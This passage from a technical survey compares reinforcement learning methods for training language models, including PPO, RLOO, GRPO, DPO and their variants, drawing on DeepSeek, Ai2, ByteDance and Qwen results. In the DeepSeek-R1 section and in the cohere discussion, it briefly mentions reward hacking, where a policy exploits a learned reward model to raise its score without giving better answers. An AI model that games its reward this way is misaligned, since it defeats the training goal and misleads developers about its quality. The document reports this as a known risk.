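| Policy gradient without clipping or bootstrapping | Yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a running average | No | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two samples | No | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | No | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
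| DPO | No | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat PPO throughout the table, but the results are weaker evidence against the critic than they first appear. With Llama, removing clipping and bootstrapping while keeping a learned critic gave the largest gain, about 20 points. Replacing that critic with a running average added at most three points on each task. Most of the remaining gain came from sampling several responses per prompt.

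The PPO baseline also looks poor. On the Llama dialogues its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO, so the policy had probably learned to give very short replies. Huang and colleagues reported a much higher win rate for PPO summaries at the same model size, although with a different judge. The Cohere team acknowledged that they had used only simulated judgments and had not studied how much each method exploits errors in the reward model.

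Google also used a variant of REINFORCE for its open Gemma models, so doing without PPO had some support at a large laboratory.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Its researchers had two objections to the critic. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to predict the reward at every token although the reward model scores only the finished answer. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses their rewards to compute the advantage:

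$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the same four answers, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages the group as a whole.

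| Answer | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

In both columns, the right answer's advantage is three times the size of a wrong answer's. Within a group, the two methods differ only in scale, although GRPO's scale changes from one question to the next.

GRPO then puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective. An answer of $n_i$ tokens contributes

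$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\,\text{KL}_{i,t}\Big]$$

The objective is the average of this over the $G$ answers, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. If a token in the right answer becomes 1.35 times as likely and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the clip caps its contribution at 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. But DeepSeek made only one update per batch when training the first GRPO model, which had 7 billion parameters, so the clip had no effect and the method was in practice REINFORCE with a group baseline.

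GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss, as DeepMind's GopherCite did, so the penalty stays out of the advantages. If $q$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the penalty is $q - \log q - 1$. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. When the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, $q$ is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19, before it is multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$.

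For 6.7-billion-parameter networks, removing the critic saves 107 of PPO's 268 GB by the earlier memory count, but every token in an answer then gets the same advantage. A wrong answer may begin with several correct steps, and GRPO discourages those along with the mistake. Over many samples, GRPO should still favor the good steps because they appear more often in right answers, but learning this takes more data than it would with a reliable critic. DeepSeek's researchers also tried a reward model that scored each reasoning step, which lets advantages differ within an answer.

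GRPO also needs several answers to each question, so at a fixed batch size it trains on fewer different questions, though it generates no more text. Groups in which every answer earns the same reward are wasted, and they can be common. A model that solves a question 5 percent of the time will fail all 16 attempts about 44 percent of the time.

DeepSeek used a pool of about 144,000 questions related to two mathematics datasets and sampled 64 answers per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, which contains competition problems. On CMATH, a Chinese test that was not in the reinforcement learning data, it rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent. These gains show that GRPO worked, but not how it compares with PPO. Two 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with PPO scored 33.0 percent on MATH,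 but DeepSeek's model had already reached 46.8 percent before reinforcement learning began.

DeepSeek first used GRPO for its 2024 model, and it trained a reward model to score the answers, as in RLHF, rather than relying on automatic checks.

### DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a much larger model. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek published the first version of the paper in January 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* that September.

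For an initial experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, hypothesizing that human examples might limit the ways of reasoning the model would explore. A program checked math answers against the known result and ran code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek used no learned reward model here because it had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the process.

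Each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The program generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 parts and made one update on each. The coefficient on the KL penalty was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the model changed, but not how far it could eventually move from its starting point.

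R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's responses grew longer throughout training, and both length and accuracy jumped after DeepSeek doubled the response limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model was much weaker outside reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran GRPO, did a round of rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning, and ran GRPO again. The second GRPO run lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added preference-based rewards from learned models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400. Longer training against such rewards could lead to reward hacking,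 where the policy raises its score without giving better answers.

The final stage trained the model on preferences, as OpenAI had done with PPO in 2022. It raised R1's score from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests in which a language model judges answers to general requests. AIME accuracy barely changed, from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. These results show that GRPO also works for preference training, although DeepSeek did not run the same stage with PPO for comparison.

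R1's clip was so wide that it hardly resembled PPO's. Guo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage and kept most of that stage's settings in the last one. In the formula above, the clip then acts only when a token's probability grows more than elevenfold, because the lower limit is below zero and a probability ratio cannot be negative. Guo and colleagues found that a narrow clip cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a wider one could make training unstable.

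### DeepSeek's own comparison with PPO

A supplement to the revised paper compares PPO and GRPO on MATH problems, using a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that activates 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO programs, but came close to GRPO's result with $\lambda$ at 1.

Xu and colleagues had set $\lambda$ to 1 for their successful PPO runs on code, and the Cohere team had found the same value best on dialogues. All three results suggest that the default $\lambda$ had hurt PPO's performance. With $\lambda$ at 1, the critic is only a baseline, like GRPO's group average, so DeepSeek's experiment compared two kinds of baseline and found little difference. However, the experiment covered only competition math, and results from a 16-billion-parameter model may not hold for a 671-billion-parameter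 one.

Guo and colleagues called GRPO more practical than PPO because it has no $\lambda$ to tune and no critic to train, but they did not claim that it had beaten a well-tuned PPO. They also expected critics to struggle with long reasoning. A model that reconsiders its work may contradict its early steps later, so it is hard to judge from a half-written answer whether the final one will be right. The objection is plausible, but the experiment did not test how a critic's accuracy changes with length.

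Their other argument concerned the KL penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so it adds up over the response and may discourage long answers, which would be a disadvantage when a model needs space to reason. But this objection is to where PPO implementations usually put the penalty, and a developer could move it into the loss while keeping the critic.

### Why automatic checks changed the balance

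When the reward is 0 or 1, a group's average reward is the share of attempts that succeeded. This average estimates the success probability that an ideal critic would predict before the first token, without requiring a second network. With sixteen attempts, its standard error is at most 12.5 percentage points. Scoring the attempts with automatic checks takes little computation compared with running a large reward model.

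Automatic checks also remove some of the reasons for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues had used it partly to keep responses close to the text on which the reward model was trained, but a program that compares an answer with a known number is just as accurate on unfamiliar text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore dropped the penalty, so the reference model no longer has to be in memory either. In the earlier count, removing the critic reduces PPO's 268 GB to 161, also removing the reward model reduces it to 134, and also removing the reference model leaves 107 GB for the policy alone.

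Automatic checks simplify PPO as well as GRPO. Xu and colleagues had already used PPO to train models on test results for code, and SimpleRL-Zero, an early follow-up to R1-Zero, also used it. But even with automatic checks, the critic remains PPO's largest avoidable overhead. DeepSeek's release of a strong model together with its recipe probably did as much to spread GRPO as any measured advantage over PPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, applied the R1-Zero recipe, including GRPO, to a range of open models.

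### Repairs to GRPO

**Dr. GRPO.** Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO's formula. It divides each answer's contribution by its length, so if two equally wrong answers have 500 and 2,000 tokens, each token of the longer one is penalized a quarter as much. This can push the policy toward long wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. This division multiplies the advantages by about four if one of 16 answers is right, but by two if half are right.

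Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed similar and wrong answers became substantially shorter. The growth in length that DeepSeek had presented as the model learning to think longer may therefore be partly due to the formula. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL, although PPO's own objective does not include it. Without the two divisions, GRPO's advantages match RLOO's up to a constant, so Dr. GRPO is roughly RLOO with PPO's clip.

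**DAPO.** Researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University could not at first reproduce DeepSeek's results. *DAPO* (2025) reports that plain GRPO brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 30 percent on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47 percent with the same starting model. Four kinds of change raised this to 50 percent in half as many training steps:

| Version, each adding to the one above | AIME 2024 |
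|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignores answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raises the upper clip from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| Penalizes answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| Weights every token equally, whatever the answer's length | 42% |
| Discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The higher clip limit gives rare tokens more room to become likely. With a limit of 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1 without reaching the limit. The team found that ordinary clipping made the model's answers nearly identical, leaving it little to learn from. The largest gain came from discarding uninformative questions and sampling more until the batch was full. Because the team added the changes one after another, the size of each gain depends partly on the order.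 The experiments covered only mathematics.

**GSPO.** Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, addressed training runs that collapsed and could not recover, even from an earlier checkpoint with new settings. They blamed GRPO's token-level ratios, which become noisy over long answers. Mixture-of-experts models make this worse, because an update can change which parts of the network process a token. In one 30-billion-parameter model, a single update changed about 10 percent of the active experts for the same text. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

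$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

In the formula, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the answer, and $n_i$ is again the answer's length in tokens. The team clipped this ratio at 0.9997 and 1.0004. An answer of 1,000 tokens reaches the upper limit when it becomes about 1.5 times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned faster for the same compute. It also trained mixture-of-experts models without storing and reusing the original choice of experts, a workaround that GRPO had needed.

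Researchers disagree about why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a preliminary test that kept the clipping of whole answers but removed the ratio as a weight on the update. The learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped, so the benefit may come from leaving out answers whose probability has changed too much. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio hides differences between tokens and that GSPO's narrow clipping range can slow learning. The first objection is a version of the old complaint that GRPO cannot tell good steps from bad ones within an answer.

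### The optimizers that developers named

The table lists the reinforcement learning methods given in several 2025 reports. The clip ranges apply to the ratio of new to old probabilities.

| Report | Models | Method named | Clip range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, January | DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | Up to 11, per token |
| *DAPO*, March | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | DAPO | 0.8 to 1.28, per token |
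| Liu and colleagues, March | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Dr. GRPO | Not stated |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo*, March | Several open base models | GRPO | Not stated |
| Meta, April | Llama 4 | None named | Not stated |
| Zheng and colleagues, July | Qwen3 | GSPO | 0.9997 to 1.0004, per answer |

Every method named in these reports uses a group of answers in place of a critic. Zheng and colleagues gave much the same reasons as DeepSeek for dropping the critic, which is large and hard to make reliable on long answers. The clip ranges vary so widely that a reader can tell little from the name "GRPO" about how tightly a developer restrained the policy.

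The table is better evidence of what developers preferred than of what worked best. Three of its six rows are research projects, and two of those trained only on mathematics problems. The Qwen team compared GSPO with a GRPO baseline whose clip range it had carefully tuned, but it ran no PPO baseline. Outside the table, StepFun's Open-Reasoner-Zero kept PPO in 2025, ByteDance returned to using a critic with VAPO soon after DAPO, and the developers of GLM-5.2 brought a critic back for training agents in 2026.

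By then, people with little hardware had nearly stopped using a critic. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, July 2026) collects advice for training with automatic checks on one or a few GPUs. It has chapters on GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO, RLOO and GSPO, but none on PPO. A later part describes a web agent trained with supervised examples, then DPO, then GSPO. Newer work has continued to refine the critic-free methods. For example, *HISPO* (September 2026) splits an answer into segments because GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as a single unit.

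## Ai2's Tülu and OLMo models: three optimizers in one laboratory

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek trained different models on different data and scored them on different tests, so readers can't tell from their reports how much of a result came from the optimizer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, went from DPO to PPO to GRPO in about 15 months and published much of its code, data and intermediate models. It builds its Tülu models on Meta's Llama models and pretrains its OLMo models itself.

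### Tülu 2: DPO at 70 billion parameters

Ai2 released Tülu 2 in November 2023. Dasigi (2025), in *Open General-purpose Language Model Adaptation*, describes the recipe as instruction tuning plus DPO on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ai2 probably chose DPO over PPO partly because it was cheaper and simpler. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, placed Tülu 2 and Zephyr among the open projects that often rely on "simpler-to-implement and cheaper pipelines".

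*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) found that DPO's effect on the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 depended on the training data. DPO on UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-scored dataset behind Zephyr, raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 69.3, instruction following from 44.2 to 52.8, and reasoning by three points, while factual knowledge, coding and safety changed by less than one point. DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3.

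### Varying one ingredient at a time

Ivison and colleagues varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and PPO's training prompts. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks grouped into six skills, then averaged the skill scores.

Data mattered most. Among models trained with DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference dataset, compared with 56.8 for the starting model.

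To compare the algorithms, the team chose five datasets, cut the larger ones to 60,908 preference pairs, and used the same pairs for DPO and PPO. PPO took its prompts from these pairs and used a reward model trained on them, so its only additional data was the text it generated. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points. It omits factual knowledge, where the two never differed by more than 0.7.

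| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
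| Mean | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO's average was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, and the difference was small but statistically significant. Nearly all of PPO's lead on safety came from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to have preferred more toxic answers. DPO picked up more of that preference than PPO did. PPO's lead on coding was more consistent across datasets, but over half of it came from DPO lowering the starting model's score. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding, while the DPO models averaged 43.5 and the PPO models 46.4.

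Ivison and colleagues also noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through a math problem step by step without being shown how, which may explain some of the reasoning gains. They left $\lambda$ at 0.95. Xu and colleagues had set it to 1, and DeepSeek later found 1 much better for math, so the lower value may have held PPO back.

A larger reward model improved PPO only slightly. When the team used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, moving from 13 to 70 billion parameters increased the gain over the starting model from 5.8 to 10.3 points. In PPO, the larger model added only 0.6 points to the average, mostly through grade-school math, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53 to 58 percent. PPO trained on GSM8K's own training questions, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, reached 62 percent, up from 46 before preference training. This needed no new labels, whereas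 DPO can't use a question until someone has collected and compared answers to it.

The team repeated the comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 65.8. Ivison and colleagues write in their text that DPO did better here, but their table shows PPO ahead. Another PPO run, with extra math and coding prompts, averaged 58.9, while the model had averaged 61.3 before preference training. PPO could still go badly wrong, even for an experienced team.

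PPO outscored DPO but took much longer to train. On UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours and PPO three days on large clusters of Google's TPU chips, with reward model training taking roughly 10 hours. Generating responses took more than 95 percent of PPO's training time. The team cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This initially made training unstable because the critic's predictions were out of date by the time the program used them. Recomputing the predictions before each update stabilized training, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, roughly DPO's score of 61.0. The 60-hour run had the same setup as the UltraFeedback model in the main comparison, which scored 62.2. Two runs of the same method can therefore differ by half a point, which makes PPO's average lead of 0.7 points look less reliable.

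### Tülu 3: DPO for preferences, PPO for checked answers

Ivison and colleagues recommended PPO with a large reward model. Five months later, in November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, which was built on Llama 3.1 and again used DPO for preference tuning. Hamish Ivison was a core contributor to Tülu 3, so the team knew the earlier result.

Ai2 tested the choice of optimizer twice. In an early trial on UltraFeedback, the team ran PPO with two settings, which averaged 54.5 and 55.5, just below the 55.7 of the supervised model they started from. Plain DPO reached 55.2. The team also tried six settings of a DPO variant that divides each response's log ratio by its length. Its scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, the highest in the trial.

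In the later trial, DPO and PPO used the same prompts and preference data, and PPO's average score was slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Lambert and colleagues had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and wrote that more compute or tuning might well have improved PPO. They chose DPO because it needed less compute.

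| | Ivison and colleagues, June 2024 | Lambert and colleagues, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Tülu 2 and a Llama 3 model | Development versions of Tülu 3 |
| DPO | Standard | Divided by response length |
| Reward model for PPO | Four versions compared | One version, untuned |
| Hardware | Google TPUs | Nvidia GPUs |
| PPO's average compared with DPO's | 0.7 points higher | Slightly lower |

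The two results are compatible. An advantage of less than a point could easily disappear when one team improves DPO and spends little effort on PPO's reward model. But the software, the hardware and the starting models also changed, so it is unclear which change mattered, even within one laboratory.

Ai2 then used PPO for the next stage, which Lambert and colleagues called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their training set had about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and an incorrect one 0, minus the usual KL penalty.

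For the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0.05. A correct answer earned 10 before the penalty, so even if the policy had become about 500 million times more likely than the reference model to write it (a log ratio of 20), the answer would still earn 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9. The penalty still mattered because, in development runs, models that moved further from the starting point usually had lower averages across all the tests. The program also gave −10 to any response that did not finish within the length limit.

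The recipe had no reward model, so there was no obvious way to initialize the critic. Lambert and colleagues compared two options on GSM8K, starting the critic from either a copy of the DPO model or a general reward model trained on preferences. Both led to better math than DPO alone, but the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and better averages. Ai2 therefore trained a reward model for Tülu 3 solely to initialize the critic. Adding its scores to the verifiable reward made the results noisier and worse on GSM8K, so the team left them out. These experiments show that PPO users should initialize the critic with care, but they did not test whether the critic was worth having, since every run had one.

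Ai2 released a single 8-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes of Tülu 3, up to 405 billion parameters, so the largest policy presumably had a critic about 2 percent of its size. The critic for the 8-billion-parameter policy was as large as the policy itself. OpenAI had also used a single reward model for all sizes of InstructGPT.

The table compares each model after DPO with the same model after PPO on verifiable rewards.

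| Test | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

The gains are modest, except on MATH at 405 billion parameters. In its newsletter, Ai2 (2025) presented that result as a sign that RLVR works better at larger scale, as DeepSeek had also found. However, DPO had lowered the largest model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so nearly half of RLVR's 7.4-point gain made up for that loss. The 70-billion-parameter run barely changed the policy, with a KL divergence well below 1, probably because the learning rate was low. A higher rate had made the divergence explode.

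The team chose the final 8-billion-parameter model from checkpoints saved every 100 steps based on MATH and IFEval results, which inflates its scores on those two tests. PPO lowered the small model's safety score from 87.2 to 85.5. The reinforcement learning runs took 520 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters, 2,880 at 70 billion and about 11,800 at 405 billion.

### From PPO to GRPO

Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, the documentation for its training code, dates the release of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1 to February 12, 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1. According to Ai2's model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, only the final reinforcement learning stage changed. Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO, which made the reward model unnecessary, and tuned the hyperparameters further. The card claims substantial improvements "across the board", while the documentation claims them for almost all of Ai2's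 tests.

This appears to be the cleanest comparison of PPO and GRPO in any developer's releases, since the base model and the two earlier stages stayed the same, but only GRPO got the extra tuning. PPO also had room to improve. Some of the 8-billion-parameter PPO runs had reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, though with worse scores elsewhere, and the team had again left $\lambda$ at 0.95, the setting that hurt PPO in DeepSeek's comparison. Tülu 3.1 is therefore good evidence that Ai2 could drop the critic without losing quality on these tasks, but weak evidence that dropping it caused the improvement.

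Ai2 changed optimizers partway through the OLMo 2 series. The documentation lists one reward model for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, and Tülu 3's PPO recipe also used a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the later 32-billion version didn't need one because Ai2 had switched to GRPO. Ai2 chose that model's hyperparameters separately, so model size, settings and optimizer all changed at once. OLMo 2 also needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3's recipe for Llama 3.1, which suggests that settings chosen for one base model may not suit another.

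*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It extended RLVR to code and general chat and made RLVR training four times as fast. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 80.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 4.6 percent for OLMo 2 at the same size. The difference can't be due to the optimizer, because the older model also used GRPO. Olmo 3 was pretrained on new data and trained to imitate many examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning.

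Ettinger and colleagues also disagree with Meta about how DPO affects later reinforcement learning. Meta had cut back DPO before reinforcement learning in Llama 4 because DPO could limit exploration. At Ai2, DPO on preference pairs chosen to improve reasoning extended what the model could do after supervised training and prepared it "for effective reinforcement learning". Differences in the preference data may explain the disagreement, but Meta did not describe its pairs.

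### What outsiders can rerun

Because Ai2 publishes each training stage, other researchers can repeat one and change a single part. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting training data, reran supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Ai2's datasets. Its GRPO stage used eight answers per question and limited token ratios to between 0.8 and 1.272, almost the same range as DAPO's. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies part of the Olmo 3 recipe, including the same preference data, to a model with a different architecture.

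Reruns also reveal settings that papers normally leave out. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrains OLMo 2's later stages using Ai2's scripts, notes that the supervised fine-tuning code averages the loss over tokens by default, whereas Ai2's logged run for the 1-billion-parameter model summed it. Lambert and colleagues had found that averaging small batches separately gives a token in a short example more weight than one in a long example, and they got better results by summing the loss so that every token counted equally. Someone who ran the scripts with the defaults would start DPO and GRPO from a different model than Ai2 did, but could discover this from Ai2's logged run or the command in its documentation.

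Whether reinforcement learning works at all can depend on the starting model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained several open models to produce one particular sentence, rewarding only an exact match. A model that already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned the task after a slow start, and one that produced it about 0.5 percent of the time never did. They also used Olmo 3's base, supervised and DPO checkpoints to study how the earlier stages affect training with random rewards, but deliberately did not study the choice of algorithm. Ai2 has also released Tülu 3 checkpoints, so a researcher could run PPO and GRPO from the same DPO model, on the same 30,000 prompts and with equal tuning, to separate the effect of the new algorithm in Tülu 3.1 from that of the extra tuning.

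## ByteDance and StepFun: PPO for long reasoning, 2025

In March 2025, a month after Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO, researchers at two Chinese companies published PPO recipes for long mathematical reasoning, the task that had made GRPO popular. A team at ByteDance traced PPO's failures to the critic and fixed it. A team at StepFun, a model developer, reported that PPO worked with almost no changes. ByteDance also worked on methods without a critic, publishing DAPO the same month, and several people, including DAPO's first author, Qiying Yu, worked on both lines of research.

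### Why the answers got shorter

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) started with the usual PPO setup, with $\lambda$ at 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so it was unlikely to favor short responses. The team then found that the advantages were too high for tokens near the start of a response.

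They blamed the critic's initialization. Stiennon and colleagues had initialized the critic with the reward model's weights in 2020, and this became common practice. But a reward model is trained only on finished responses and tends to rate unfinished text low, while a critic must predict the outcome from unfinished text. A critic copied from a reward model therefore starts with a low prediction that rises as the response nears completion, so almost every token seems to improve the outcome.

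If the prediction rises by 0.01 with each token, every one-step error is +0.01. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, these errors add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2 for a token far from the end, but only 0.08 for the tenth token from the end. The early tokens get this extra credit whether the answer is right or wrong. According to Yuan and colleagues, the policy therefore learned to favor early tokens, and its answers got shorter. Ai2 had found that a reward model was a good starting point for the critic on grade-school math, but those solutions are short, so the bias builds up over fewer tokens.

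The usual $\lambda$ also kept the final reward from correcting the critic. At 0.95, the reward's weight in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier is only

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. The critic's training target includes the advantage estimate used to train the policy, so at tokens far from the end of an answer, the critic learns almost entirely from its own later predictions, including their errors.

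### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues trained the critic alone before they began training the policy. They froze the policy, sampled answers from it and taught the critic to predict the rewards those answers earned. They tried 50, 100 and 150 steps of this critic training, and 100 worked best.

They also used different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic's was 1, which makes its target the reward actually received. The policy's stayed at 0.95 because the team expected noise to harm the policy's updates more than the critic's.

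They called the combination value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. The table shows the share of AIME problems solved per attempt, at two limits on text length.

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6% | Not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| PPO with pretrained critic, no separate lambdas | 29.4% | Not reported |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

VC-PPO beat GRPO by ten points on AIME at the longer limit, but its training questions included all earlier AIME problems, and the lead did not carry over to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GRPO scored 49.4 percent and VC-PPO 48.8. GRPO's AIME score also varies between teams. It was 39 percent here, but starting from the same Qwen model, the DAPO team got 30 percent and DeepSeek got 47, so differences in data and tuning can change the score by more than VC-PPO's lead.

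The team held the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the policy's. Accuracy was 34.3 percent at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek had both found 1 to be the best setting for PPO, but standard PPO uses one $\lambda$ for both networks, so a value of 1 may have helped in their experiments mainly by giving the critic better targets.

### A lambda that rises with length

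A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a third repair for the critic. The weights in GAE's sum, $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$, add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. This number is roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks before it relies on the critic's prediction. At 0.95 it is 20 tokens, whether the answer has 400 tokens or 16,000. VAPO makes it proportional to the answer's length $l$:

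$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so the estimate looks ahead by 5 percent of the answer.

| Length of answer | Tokens ahead | λ | Weight on the reward after 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.98 | 13% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.995 | 61% |
| 16,000 | 800 | 0.99875 | 88% |

This links the last few hundred tokens of a long answer directly to the result. At the first token of any long answer, however, the reward's weight is about two billionths, so the advantage there still depends on the critic. The formula can only work well if the critic has already learned to predict the outcome, which is the purpose of the pretraining and the critic's own $\lambda$ of 1.

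VAPO also borrowed from critic-free methods. It took the higher upper clip and equal token weighting from DAPO, and followed GRPO in sampling 16 answers to each question. It also added an imitation loss, with a weight of 0.1, that raises the probability of the correct answers the policy has sampled. Correct answers to hard questions are rare, and the team wanted to learn as much as possible from each one.

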